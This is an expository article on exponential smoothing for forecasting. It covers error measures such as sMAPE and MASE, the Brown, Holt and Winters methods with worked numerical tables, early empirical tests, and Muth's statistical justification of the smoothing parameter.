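# Exponential smoothing: how it weights past observations and how much data it needs

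## Forecasting a series from its own past

Exponential smoothing is a family of methods for forecasting a quantity from its own past values. In the simplest version, the forecast is a weighted average of past observations, with more weight on newer ones. Companies use it to forecast sales and plan stock. It needs no outside data and no theory of why the quantity changes, so forecasters can apply it to almost any record of numbers, even a very short one. However, its forecasts are often unreliable for annual and half-yearly data, where records are usually short.

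### What a series contains

A time series is a list of measurements of one quantity taken at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales or a country's yearly electricity use. *Time series components*, a chapter of the textbook *Demand Forecasting for Executives and Professionals*, describes the parts that a forecasting model must handle. The level is the centre of the series, which would remain without the other parts. The trend is a predictable rise or fall in that level. Seasonality is a pattern that repeats over a fixed cycle, such as the jump in consumer sales every December. Noise is the random variation left over, which no method can forecast.

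Trend and seasonality can each be additive or multiplicative. In the additive form, the series grows by a fixed amount each period, or sales rise by a fixed number of units every December. In the multiplicative form, the growth or the December rise is a percentage, so it gets larger as the series does. Booms and recessions are neither trend nor seasonality, because they come at irregular intervals.

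The forecaster sees only the total of these parts and has to guess how it divides. A yearly series of 97, 102, 104 could reflect a trend of three or four units a year, a single jump after the first year, or a flat level with some noise. *Time series components* sensibly uses long-run persistence as the test of a real trend, but three years of data are too few to apply it.

The frequency of a series, written m, is the number of observations per year. Over fifteen years, the total number of observations, n, is 15 for annual data, 30 for half-yearly data and 180 for monthly data. The monthly series has twelve times as many observations as the annual one but less than twelve times as much information, because it still contains only fifteen Decembers and covers the same fifteen years of any slow trend. A monthly model must also estimate a seasonal pattern, whereas yearly data usually has little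 seasonality to estimate. Half-yearly data can also be seasonal, but it provides few observations for estimating the pattern.

### The last value and the average

Two very simple forecasts mark the ends of the range in which exponential smoothing operates. The naive forecast repeats the last observation. The mean forecast averages all the observations so far. Writing y₁ to yₙ for the observations and ŷ for a forecast:

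naive: ŷ = yₙ

mean: ŷ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

The mean forecast and the naive forecast each give the same number for next year as for ten years from now. Nau, in *Notes on forecasting with moving averages*, calls them two extremes because the mean weights all past values equally, while the naive forecast uses only the last one.

According to *Low-hanging fruit*, another chapter of the demand-forecasting textbook, the mean is the best possible forecast when the data fluctuate randomly around a fixed level. The naive forecast is the best possible for a random walk, a series in which every value equals the previous one plus new random noise. Because the level itself wanders, older observations add no information to the latest one.

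If fifteen annual values average 100 and the sixteenth is 132, the mean forecast rises from 100 to 102, while the naive forecast rises to 132. If the 132 was a fluke, the naive forecast for the next year will be far too high. If the level really has moved to 132, the mean will be far too low for a long time, reaching only about 113 after ten years at 132. *Exponential Smoothing*, a set of course notes, says that the mean has low variance but potentially high bias, and that the naive forecast has the reverse. Variance here is how much the forecast varies because of noise in the data, and bias is how far off it is on average.

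Most real series are neither perfectly steady nor perfect random walks, so a forecaster will often want something between the plain average of all past observations and the latest observation alone. *Simple exponential smoothing*, from Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, presents the method as a weighted average between these extremes, with weights that shrink exponentially as observations get older. The faster the weights shrink, the closer the forecast is to the latest observation, and the slower they shrink, the closer it is to the plain average.

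The two extremes also serve as benchmarks, and they are harder to beat than they look. *Low-hanging fruit* cites a 2014 article by Morlidge, who found that across multiple businesses half of the forecasts were no better than the naive one. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that when a series is a true random walk, no method has any real predictive power beyond repeating the last value, so a more elaborate method can outperform that forecast in a test only by chance.

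### Fitting the past and forecasting the future

To compare forecasts, one needs errors. The one-step error is an observation minus the forecast made for it one period earlier:

eₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ

where ŷₜ uses only the observations up to period t − 1. A positive error means the forecast was too low. (Some forecasters subtract the other way round, which flips the sign but leaves the size alone.) For the series 97, 102, 104, the naive method has one-step errors of 5 and 2. There is no error for the first year because there was nothing to repeat.

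The horizon, h, is the number of periods ahead being forecast. A forecast for three years ahead has a horizon of 3 on annual data, 6 on half-yearly data and 36 on monthly data. Errors usually grow with the horizon, so an accuracy figure means little unless the horizon is stated.

Fitting a model means choosing its numbers so that it comes as close as possible to the past data. A close fit is easy to get, and *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, also from Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, warns that the errors left over after fitting don't reliably indicate how large the true forecast errors will be. Forecasters therefore usually split the series, fitting the model on the earlier part (the training data) and measuring its errors on the later part (the test data). Software may print the errors for both parts under similar names.

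A close fit to past values can be misleading. Suppose the series 97, 102, 104 has a constant level of 100 and the rest is noise. A forecaster who doesn't know this draws the best-fitting straight line through the three points. The line rises by 3.5 a year and passes through 97.5, 101 and 104.5, so it misses the data by 0.67 on average. The mean of the three values, 101, misses by 2.67 on average, four times as much.

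The line forecasts 108 for year 4 and the mean forecasts 101, against a true level of 100. By year 6 the line has reached 115, because its slope, which came entirely from noise, adds 3.5 each year. This is overfitting, in which a model flexible enough to fit the noise does so and then projects it into the future.

These three numbers were chosen partly to make the line look bad, but it also forecasts poorly in general when the true level is constant. If the noise in each year is independent and equally large, the line's forecast for year 4 has seven times the variance of the mean's forecast, and its forecast for year 6 has twenty-five times. But if the series really were growing by 3.5 a year, the line would be right and the mean would fall further behind every year. Three observations aren't enough to distinguish between these two cases.

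More flexible curves do even worse. SAS's *Using information criteria to select forecasting model (Part 1)* (2016) uses four weeks of sales, 5, 6, 4 and 7 units, to illustrate the choice of a forecasting model. A cubic curve has four adjustable coefficients, so it can pass through all four points with no error. However, the same curve forecasts sales of 23 units in the next week and 60 in the week after. A forecaster who judged models by fit alone would have to choose this curve, even though its forecasts are too implausible to use for ordering stock.

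Test data would immediately show that the cubic forecasts poorly, but a short series has few observations to spare. Holding back five of fifteen annual observations leaves ten for fitting, and the five test errors all come from one period, which may have been unusual. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a partial remedy called the rolling origin, in which the forecaster makes a forecast from one date, moves the date forward, forecasts again, and collects the errors from all the dates. They note that the earliest of these forecasts may be based on very little data. Sometimes it is better to give up on the complicated model. *Forecast Quality* (2026), a set of slides from a forecasting workshop in Kigali, recommends a simple baseline such as the historical average when a series is too short or too noisy to model reliably.

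### Two measures of accuracy

A forecaster with one series can use the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. The MAE is in the units of the data, so it can't be used to compare series of different sizes. *Error measures*, from the demand-forecasting textbook, gives the example of an MAE of 15, which is excellent if demand averages 2,000 and poor if it averages 30. Studies that test methods on thousands of series need a measure without units, and two are used often.

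The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, sMAPE, divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value, and then averages the results over the horizon:

sMAPE = (100 / h) × Σ |yₙ₊ᵢ − ŷₙ₊ᵢ| / ((|yₙ₊ᵢ| + |ŷₙ₊ᵢ|) / 2), summed over i = 1, …, h

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) runs from 0 to 200 per cent, and lower is better. It appeals because, unlike an ordinary percentage error, it stays the same when the forecast and the actual value are swapped. R-bloggers' *Errors on percentage errors* traces almost the same formula to Armstrong in 1985 and the current name to Makridakis in 1993.

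Despite being called symmetric, sMAPE penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. In an example from *Error measures*, the actual value is 10, and a forecast of 9 scores 10.5 per cent while a forecast of 11 scores 9.5. If the actual value is zero, any positive forecast scores 200 per cent, whether it was 1 or 1,000. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, concludes from a list of such defects that sMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and that forecasters should not use it. Several of the defects concern counts and zeros, and matter much less for a yearly series that stays far above zero. The large forecasting competitions reported their results in sMAPE, so anyone reading those results needs to understand the measure.

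Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, MASE, as a replacement. It divides the MAE of the forecasts by the average one-step error that the naive method would have made on the training data:

MASE = MAE / Q, where Q = (|y₂ − y₁| + |y₃ − y₂| + … + |yₙ − yₙ₋₁|) / (n − 1)

For seasonal data, forecasters often calculate Q by comparing each value with the one from the same season a year earlier instead. A MASE of 2 means the forecast errors were about twice as large as the naive method's typical one-step error on past data. MASE works with zeros in the data unless every value is the same, which makes Q zero.

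A forecast can have a MASE above 1 and still beat the naive forecast, because MASE usually divides the forecast's error over several steps ahead by the naive forecast's error one step ahead. *Error measures* cites a 2011 study by Athanasopoulos and colleagues with values of 1.38 on monthly data, 1.43 on quarterly data and 2.28 on yearly data, and says that quite competitive methods can produce such figures.

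To apply both measures to the three-year example, suppose the next two years are 99 and 103. The naive one-step errors on the past data were 5 and 2, so Q is 3.5.

| Method | MAE on the past | Forecasts for years 4 and 5 | MAE on years 4 and 5 | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.67 | 108 and 111.5 | 8.75 | 8.3% | 2.50 |
| Mean | 2.67 | 101 and 101 | 2.00 | 2.0% | 0.57 |
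| Naive | 3.50 | 104 and 104 | 3.00 | 2.9% | 0.86 |

The line drops from first place to last on new data. A second caution about the table is that Q is an average of only two numbers. With the same first and last values, changing the second observation from 102 to 99 would leave Q at 3.5, but changing it to 107 would raise Q to 6.5 and cut the MASE of any given set of forecast errors by almost half. Q is noisy on very short series, which is one reason researchers average these measures over many series before ranking methods.

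Exponential smoothing is a compromise between the mean and the naive forecast. Some versions also estimate a slope, which carries the same risks as the straight-line forecast above. The remaining questions are how the method weights past observations, how a forecaster chooses among its versions, and how much data is needed for that choice and the estimates to be meaningful.

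## 1944–1960: Weighted averages for level and trend

### Submarines and spare parts

Robert G. Brown devised exponential smoothing as an operations research analyst for the US Navy during the Second World War, according to Everette Gardner's 2005 review of the field, *Exponential Smoothing*. In 1944 Brown had to build a model to track submarines. A mechanical computer called a ball-disk integrator used the location data to estimate a submarine's velocity and how far ahead of it a destroyer should aim its depth charges. A running average that favours the latest readings suits this problem because any single position reading may be wrong and an old one is out of date. Brown's model was essentially such an average, applied to a continuous signal.

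In the early 1950s Brown adapted the idea to data that arrive at regular intervals and developed versions for trends and seasonality. One early use was forecasting demand for spare parts in Navy stores. The Navy adopted the method throughout its inventory systems during that decade because, according to Gardner, it saved data storage. Brown presented the work at an operations research conference in 1956 and published his first book on it in 1959.

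The storage problem came from the moving average, the usual method at the time, which is the plain average of the latest N observations. Updating it means adding the newest observation and dropping the oldest, which requires storing all N. *An Empirical Test of Exponential Smoothing* (Astrachan and Sherbrooke, 1964), a report for the US Air Force, notes that N was often 12 or 24 months. The simplest form of exponential smoothing needs only one stored number per item. *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages* (Winters, 1960) describes firms that apply stock rules to tens or even hundreds of thousands of products. For 100,000 products, a 12-month moving average requires storing 1.2 million past sales figures, compared with 100,000 averages for simple exponential smoothing.

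That saving hardly matters now, but it explains the method's design. The forecaster computes each new forecast from the newest observation and a few stored numbers, and can discard the rest of the history.

Charles Holt, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, worked independently of Brown with funding from the Office of Naval Research. He developed a similar method for trends and a quite different one for seasonal data, and described both in a 1957 memorandum. Forecasters cited the memorandum for decades before a journal published it as *Forecasting seasonals and trends by exponentially weighted moving averages* (2004). Most of them learned of its contents from a 1960 article by Holt's student Peter Winters, which tested the methods on real sales figures. Forecasters still call the full version, with level, slope and seasonal terms, the Holt-Winters method.

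### One stored number

Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level, ℓ. When a new observation y arrives, the forecaster replaces the old level with a weighted average of the observation and the old level:

ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)ℓₜ₋₁

The forecaster has to choose the smoothing parameter α, a number between 0 and 1. The calculation also needs a starting level, ℓ₀, to combine with the first observation. The forecast for every future period is the latest level.

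Moving the terms around gives a second form of the same equation:

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + αeₜ, where eₜ = yₜ − ℓₜ₋₁

Here eₜ is the one-step error, because the old level was the forecast for period t. If the forecast was 4 too low and α is 0.5, the level goes up by 2. Brown and Holt originally used the first form, while Gardner prefers the second as simpler. Brown and Meyer (1961), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Exponential Smoothing*, describe the method as a formal version of the familiar learning process. The second form makes the similarity easy to see, since a person who expected 20 and saw 24 would probably expect a little more than 20 next time.

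With α = 1 the level jumps to each new observation, which gives the naive forecast, and with α = 0 it stays at its starting value. The mean forecast, which textbooks often place at the α = 0 end of the range, follows the same error-correction rule with α equal to 1/t, so the tenth observation moves the mean by a tenth of the error and the hundredth by a hundredth. Simple smoothing keeps α fixed, so an error of a given size moves the level as much at the hundredth observation as at the tenth, and the level can keep up with a series that drifts.

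The table below applies the recursion to five annual observations, 20, 24, 22, 27 and 25, with a starting level of 20.

| Year | Observation | Error, α = 0.5 | Level, α = 0.5 | Error, α = 0.2 | Level, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20.00 | 0 | 20.00 |
| 2 | 24 | 4.00 | 22.00 | 4.00 | 20.80 |
| 3 | 22 | 0 | 22.00 | 1.20 | 21.04 |
| 4 | 27 | 5.00 | 24.50 | 5.96 | 22.23 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.50 | 24.75 | 2.77 | 22.79 |

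The forecast for year 6 is 24.75 with α = 0.5 and 22.79 with α = 0.2. No error in either column is negative. Five values are weak evidence, but a long run of positive errors would mean that the series is rising and the level is lagging behind it.

### The weights on past observations

Each level contains the one before it, which contains the one before that. To see how much each observation contributes, one can substitute the equation for ℓ₁ into the equation for ℓ₂:

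ℓ₂ = αy₂ + (1 − α)ℓ₁ = αy₂ + α(1 − α)y₁ + (1 − α)²ℓ₀

Repeating the substitution up to period n gives:

ℓₙ = αyₙ + α(1 − α)yₙ₋₁ + α(1 − α)²yₙ₋₂ + … + α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹y₁ + (1 − α)ⁿℓ₀

The observation j periods older than the latest one has the weight α(1 − α)ʲ. The smoothing is called "exponential" because each step back in time multiplies the weight by the same factor, 1 − α. After n observations, the starting level has the remaining weight, (1 − α)ⁿ, so all the weights add up to 1.

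Hyndman and Athanasopoulos tabulate these weights for several values of α in *Simple exponential smoothing*. Two of their columns show the range. The last row, added here, covers all older observations.

| Observation | Weight at α = 0.2 | Weight at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0.2000 | 0.8000 |
| 1 period older | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| 2 periods older | 0.1280 | 0.0320 |
| 3 periods older | 0.1024 | 0.0064 |
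| 4 periods older | 0.0819 | 0.0013 |
| 5 periods older | 0.0655 | 0.0003 |
| All older data and the starting level | 0.2621 | 0.0001 |

With α = 0.8, the latest two observations carry 96 per cent of the weight, and the forecast is close to the naive one. They carry 36 per cent with α = 0.2. The second-latest observation has a weight of 0.16 in both columns, because each weight is the product of 0.2 and 0.8.

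For the five-value series, the weights at α = 0.5 are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.03125, and the starting level also has a weight of 0.03125. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives 12.5 + 6.75 + 2.75 + 1.5 + 0.625 + 0.625 = 24.75, the same result as the recursion.

At α = 0.2 the starting level has a weight of 0.33, more than any of the five observations, so the forecast of 22.79 is lower than both the latest value, 25, and the mean of all five, 23.6. Simple smoothing is a compromise between the latest value and the mean only when the starting level has little weight left, which is often not the case with a short series.

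In *Some Remarks on Exponential Smoothing*, a technical report from the Naval Postgraduate School, Zehna (1966) raised a related complaint about Brown's second book. Starting from zero, which seems natural in a stock-control system because there was no demand before the item existed, makes the weights on the actual data add up to less than 1, so the forecast comes out too low. In the example with α = 0.2, a starting level of zero would give a forecast of 16.23, lower than every observation in the series. The complaint mattered in practice because the Navy's supply command was by then using the method widely and relying on Brown's book as almost the only text about it.

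### Half-life and mean age

It is hard to tell from α alone how far back a forecast reaches. Two other numbers are easier to interpret. The half-life is the number of periods after which an observation's weight has halved:

half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − α)

In a long series, it is also the number of recent periods that together hold half of the total weight. The mean age is the average age of the data behind the forecast, with each observation's age multiplied by its weight. Counting the latest observation as age zero, the sum works out to:

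mean age = (1 − α) / α

| α | Half-life in periods | Mean age in periods | Moving average with the same mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 9 | 19 periods |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 4 | 9 periods |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 periods |

Half-life and mean age are measured in intervals between observations, so the same α reaches much further back in time on annual data than on monthly data. At α = 0.1, monthly data have a half-life of about six and a half months and a mean age of nine months, so a forecast of a product's sales reflects a fairly recent period. On annual data, those figures become six and a half years and nine years. An annual forecast made at the end of 2025 with α = 0.1 and a long history would put 48 per cent of its weight on observations from 2018 and earlier.

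A forecaster who uses the same α for data of a different frequency therefore unintentionally changes how fast the weights fall over time. With α = 0.2 on monthly data, an observation keeps 7 per cent of its original weight after twelve months. To make weights fall that fast on annual data, α would have to be 0.93. Conversely, α = 0.2 on annual data corresponds to about 0.11 on half-yearly data and 0.02 on monthly data.

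These conversions match the speed at which the weights fall, but they don't show which speed is best. The best-fitting smoothing parameter can be high for annual data. In a worked example from *Simple exponential smoothing*, it was 0.83 for Saudi Arabia's yearly oil production, which means a half-life of under five months and a mean age of about ten weeks. When production fell from 510 million tonnes in 2008 to 457 million in 2009, the estimated level dropped from 507 to 465 in one step. The final forecast, from data up to 2013, was 542.68, practically the same as the naive forecast, which would repeat the last observation of 542.34.

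The last column of the table comes from a comparison that helped early users to choose α. In a moving average of N periods the ages run from 0 to N − 1, so the mean age is (N − 1)/2. Setting this equal to (1 − α)/α and solving gives:

α = 2 / (N + 1)

Astrachan and Sherbrooke show that a second criterion, equal variance, leads to the same formula. If the observations are independent and vary around a fixed mean with variance σ², a moving average has variance σ²/N and a smoothed average has variance σ²α/(2 − α). These are equal when α = 2/(N + 1). Technical Analysis of Stocks & Commodities (2013) traces the formula to Brown's 1963 book and says that it became popular with stock-market analysts after a 1984 article.

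The two averages still weight the data differently. A nine-period moving average gives each of the latest nine observations 11 per cent and everything older nothing. Smoothing with α = 0.2 gives 20 per cent to the latest observation and still leaves 13 per cent for data more than nine periods back. As Astrachan and Sherbrooke warn, their forecasts can therefore differ substantially. (Some authors, including Nau, count age from the period being forecast, which adds one to every mean age given here.)

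### What happens when the series is rising

The mean age also determines how badly simple smoothing does on a trend. If the data behind a level are on average four years old, and the series has been rising steadily, then the level is roughly where the series stood four years ago. Zehna derives the exact result. For a series that rises by b each period, starting from a correct level, the level after t periods is too low by:

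b × (1 − α)/α × (1 − (1 − α)ᵗ)

The last factor approaches 1 as t grows, so the expression approaches the slope multiplied by the mean age. With α = 0.2 and a rise of 1 unit a year, the level ends up 4 units below the current value. The forecast is then 5 units too low for next year and 9 units too low for five years ahead.

Raising α shortens the lag but lets more noise into the level. Even α = 1, which gives the naive forecast, misses all the growth still to come. A set of university lecture slides, also titled *Exponential Smoothing*, fits several methods to Australia's annual population up to 2010 and tests them on the years to 2017. The best-fitting α for simple smoothing was 1.00, and its forecasts were still off by 1.45 million people on average. Holt's method, which adds a slope, was off by 0.13 million. Few series grow as smoothly as a national population, so this is close to the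 best case for adding a slope.

Brown solved this by smoothing the series twice. On a steady trend with slope b, the smoothed series lags behind the data by b(1 − α)/α. Smoothing it again with the same α doubles the lag, so the gap between the two smoothed series is also b(1 − α)/α. Adding this gap to the first smoothed series gives the current level, and multiplying the gap by α/(1 − α) gives the slope. Because both estimates use the same α, a forecaster who wants the level to react quickly must accept a slope that also reacts quickly.

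### Holt's two recursions

Holt gave the slope a smoothing parameter of its own. The method stores two numbers, the level ℓ and the slope b, and updates each with a weighted average:

ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β*(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β*)bₜ₋₁

The first line differs from simple smoothing in only one place. The new observation is now averaged with ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁, the old level moved forward by one period of growth. The second line treats the latest change in level as a new reading of the slope, and averages it with the old slope. To forecast h periods ahead, the forecaster extends a straight line from the latest level:

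ŷₙ₊ₕ = ℓₙ + h × bₙ

Holt's method also has an error-correction form. The one-step error is now eₜ = yₜ − (ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁), and a little algebra gives:

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + αeₜ

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + αβ*eₜ

The product αβ* appears so often that many authors write it as β, without the star. The two are easy to confuse, and software may print either one. Gardner complains of "an appalling variety of notation" in this field, with some authors changing theirs from one paper to the next.

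Applied to the same five observations, with α = 0.5, β* = 0.2, a starting level of 20 and a starting slope of 1, the method gives:

| Year | Observation | Forecast | Error | New level | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21.00 | −1.00 | 20.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 24 | 21.40 | 2.60 | 22.70 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 22 | 23.86 | −1.86 | 22.93 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 27 | 23.90 | 3.10 | 25.45 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 25 | 26.74 | −1.74 | 25.87 | 1.11 |

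In year 2, for example, the forecast was 20.50 + 0.90 = 21.40 and the observation was 24, so the error was 2.60. Adding half the error to the forecast gives the new level, 21.40 + 1.30 = 22.70. Adding a tenth of the error (0.5 × 0.2) to the slope raises it from 0.90 to 1.16.

The forecast for year 6 is 25.87 + 1.11 = 26.98, and the forecast for year 10 is 25.87 + 5 × 1.11 = 31.42. With the same α, simple smoothing forecast 24.75 for both years. The errors now alternate in sign, which suggests that the slope has removed the lag.

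But much of the difference at year 10 comes from the assumed starting slope of 1. Starting from a slope of 0, the same data would have given a final slope of 0.75 and a forecast of 29.02 for year 10. Because the forecast is a straight line, the error caused by a wrong slope also grows with the horizon. A later variant, the damped trend, shrinks the slope at each step ahead so that the forecast levels off.

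### Why old observations get negative weight

Simple smoothing gives past observations exponentially decaying weights, α(1 − α)ʲ. Textbooks often describe the whole family this way, but the weights in Holt's method follow a different pattern, and with the parameters above some of them are negative.

A past observation's weight is how much the forecast would change if that observation had been 1 unit higher and everything else had stayed the same. This is true because both recursions only add terms and multiply them by fixed numbers.

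Adding one unit to the latest observation raises its error by 1, which raises the level by 0.5 and the slope by 0.1. The one-step forecast is the sum of the level and the slope, so it rises by 0.6.

If the extra unit came one period earlier, it raises the forecast for the next observation by 0.6. That observation hasn't changed, so its error is 0.6 lower. Correcting for this error cuts the 0.6 increase in the level by half, to 0.3, and the 0.1 increase in the slope by 0.06, to 0.04. The weight is the sum of what remains, 0.34.

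For the observation one period further back, the same steps leave 0.17 in the level and 0.006 in the slope, for a weight of 0.176. After another period, the correction is larger than the 0.006 left in the slope, so the observation's effect on the slope becomes negative.

| Observation | Effect on level | Effect on slope | Weight, one step ahead | Weight, five steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
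| 1 period older | 0.300 | 0.040 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 2 periods older | 0.170 | 0.006 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 3 periods older | 0.088 | −0.012 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 4 periods older | 0.038 | −0.019 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| 5 periods older | 0.009 | −0.021 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| 6 periods older | −0.006 | −0.020 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| 7 periods older | −0.013 | −0.017 | −0.03 | −0.10 |

From the third weight onwards, each weight in either column equals (2 − α − αβ*) times the previous weight, minus (1 − α) times the weight before that. Here the multipliers are 1.4 and 0.5, so the third weight is 1.4 × 0.34 − 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.176. In simple smoothing, the weights decline so regularly because each depends only on the previous one.

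The negative weights arise because the forecast extends the slope, which measures how far the series has risen from its older values to its newer ones. If an older value had been higher, the rise would have been smaller and the forecast lower. The least-squares line from the previous section behaves the same way. Its forecast of 108 for year 4 is the sum of the values 97, 102 and 104 with weights of −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3. If the first value had been 100 instead of 97, the line would have been flatter and the forecast would have been 106.

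Any method that continues straight lines must use some negative weights if its forecast is a weighted sum of past values. The weights must add up to 1, or the forecast would be wrong for a flat line. If the past observations lie exactly on a rising line, their weighted average lies on the same line, at the weighted mean of their ages. To forecast one period ahead, that mean age must be −1. Past observations have ages of zero or more, so positive weights alone can't produce a negative mean. For a forecast five periods ahead, the mean age must be −5, which is why the negative weights in the last column are larger.

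With the parameters used here, the positive weights in the one-step forecast add up to about 1.21 and the negative ones to about −0.21. Some weights are negative unless β* = 0. In that case the slope stays at its starting value regardless of the data, so the weights on the observations are the same as in simple smoothing.

The last column also shows that including a slope makes the forecast more sensitive to noise. A five-step forecast moves by a full unit for each one-unit change in the latest observation, whereas a simple smoothing forecast with the same α would move by half a unit. If the true level is constant, each year's noise is independent with the same variance, and the history is long, the five-step forecast from Holt's method has about four times the variance of the forecast from simple smoothing.

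### Winters's seasonal terms

Winters's version multiplies the trend line by a seasonal factor, such as 1.3 for a month in which sales usually run 30 per cent above the level. There is one factor for each season, so monthly data have twelve, half-yearly data have two and annual data need none. When a new figure arrives, the forecaster divides it by last year's factor for the same month and uses the result in place of yₜ in Holt's level equation. The forecaster then updates the factor in the same way as the level and slope, using sₜ = γ(yₜ/ℓₜ) + (1 − γ)sₜ₋ₘ, where γ is a third smoothing parameter and sₜ₋ₘ is the factor from a year earlier. A forecast is the straight line from Holt's method multiplied by the latest factor for that month. An additive version adds and subtracts seasonal amounts instead. Each factor changes only once a year, so poor starting values take much longer to fade from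 the seasonal terms than from the level.

### Did it forecast better?

Winters tested this full version on three sales records: a cooking utensil (84 months), paint in one colour and can size (30 two-month periods) and cellars dug for prefabricated houses (84 months). The first two or three years of each record supplied the starting values. An IBM 650 computer then moved through the rest of the record, forecasting one period ahead and updating the level, slope and seasonal factor each time. Winters tried many combinations of the three parameters and ran two simpler methods on the same data. The table gives the standard deviation of the one-step forecast errors in units sold, so lower is better.

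| Method | Cooking utensil | Paint | Cellars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt-Winters, best parameters for each record | 479 | 83.5 | 19.0 |
| Holt-Winters, α = 0.2, γ = 0.4, β* = 0.1 for all | 494 | 85.5 | 22.2 |
| Average of the past year × seasonal factor | 512 | 97.5 | 22.6 |
| Average of the last two periods | 733 | 177.9 | 28.6 |

Winters concluded that the method forecast better than conventional methods and needed less storage. On monthly data it keeps 14 numbers per product (a level, a slope and twelve seasonal factors), while the better of the two conventional methods needs 24 (twelve past sales figures and twelve factors).

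The accuracy claim is weaker than the first row suggests, because Winters picked the best parameters using errors from the same periods that the table reports, which no forecaster can do in practice. Using one setting for all three records removes part of this advantage and shrinks the lead over the yearly average to 4 per cent for the utensil, 12 per cent for the paint and 2 per cent for the cellars. Even this setting was among the best that Winters found on the same data, and three products are a small sample.

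In the parameter search, the errors hardly changed near the best values, so a firm could reasonably use one setting for a large class of products. Far from those values, the errors could be very large. For the utensil, α = 0.2 with γ = 0.8 and β* = 1 gave a standard deviation of 20,850, more than forty times the minimum. For the cellars, the best values of γ and β* were both zero, which means that the forecasts were best when the original slope and seasonal factors were left unchanged. Winters explained that a parameter should be large when the quantity it controls drifts, and small when the quantity is stable or the data are noisy. A zero therefore means that the first estimate was good enough to keep, not that there is no trend or seasonality.

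A larger test came from the Air Force, which wanted to know whether to follow the Navy. Astrachan and Sherbrooke compared smoothing with the averaging methods then in use, first on 272 parts for the B-52 bomber and 27 for the Falcon missile at two bases, then on ten quarters of depot records for 425 cheaper B-52 items. Smoothing was not significantly more accurate on any of the three data sets, but they thought its computational advantages might still be valuable. For the cheaper items, no method became much more accurate when it used more than a year of past data. Demand for spare parts is unusually erratic, so this result may not carry over to other series.

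Astrachan and Sherbrooke considered the choice of α no easier to justify than the choice of N in a moving average, and they doubted that anyone could determine the true best value for a large supply system. Trying several values on past data would show which one had worked best so far, but would not guarantee that it would continue to do so. Winters had also set aside the question of which kinds of series the method is optimal for, and referred readers to a forthcoming paper by John Muth, a colleague at Carnegie.

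## 1960–2008: From a forecasting rule to a statistical model

For decades, critics called exponential smoothing ad hoc because it turned past values into forecasts without any theory of how those values arise. In the review *Exponential Smoothing*, Gardner recalls that in 1985 many forecasters still thought they should disregard the method because it was either ad hoc or only a special case of a wider class of models called ARIMA.

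The criticism had merit, because Winters could find good smoothing parameters only by trying many combinations, and the method's forecast was a single number with no range around it. A statistical model describes how the data arise and how large the random part is, so forecasters can use it to estimate the parameters and to calculate a range around each forecast.

However, the critics' alternatives were not always more accurate. In 1986 Wright proposed a version of smoothing for series with missing observations, which gives the gaps zero weight and weights the other observations by age. Aldrin and Damsleth objected in 1989 that Wright's method had no statistical rationale, and derived optimal weights from ARIMA models instead. According to Gardner, they tried their elaborate procedure on two series and got about the same results as with Wright's method.

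### Muth's random walk with noise

John Muth's 1960 paper, which Winters mentioned, had already offered one answer to the charge. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* explains that Muth worked backwards from a rule the economist Milton Friedman had suggested in 1956. Friedman had proposed that people forecast their income with exponentially declining weights on past income, and defended this only as plausible. Muth looked for a kind of series for which these forecasts would be the best possible.

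The series that Muth found is a random walk observed with noise:

yₜ = μₜ + vₜ

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + wₜ

Here μ is the true level, which changes by a random amount w each period, and v is noise that affects only one observation. In Friedman's setting, w might be a promotion and v a one-off bonus. The forecaster sees only y and can't tell how much of a surprise will last.

In the lecture's worked case, w has a standard deviation of 1 and v has one of 5, so their variances are 1 and 25. After a long history, the forecaster's estimate of the level has an error variance of 5.52 just before each new observation, which has an error variance of 25. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each in inverse proportion to its variance, so the observation gets a weight of 5.52 / (5.52 + 25) = 0.181. Combining them cuts the error variance to 4.52. The level's next step adds a variance of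 1, which brings the error variance back to 5.52, so the next observation gets the same weight. This is simple exponential smoothing with α = 0.181.

The best α depends only on the ratio of the two variances. If r is the variance of w divided by the variance of v, then:

α² / (1 − α) = r, or α = (√(r² + 4r) − r) / 2

With r = 0.04, as in the lecture's case, this gives α = 0.181. Equal variances give α = 0.62. As r rises, α approaches 1 and the forecast approaches the naive one, because nearly all of each surprise is a lasting change in the level. The same forecast is best for every horizon, since the level's future steps are as likely to go down as up.

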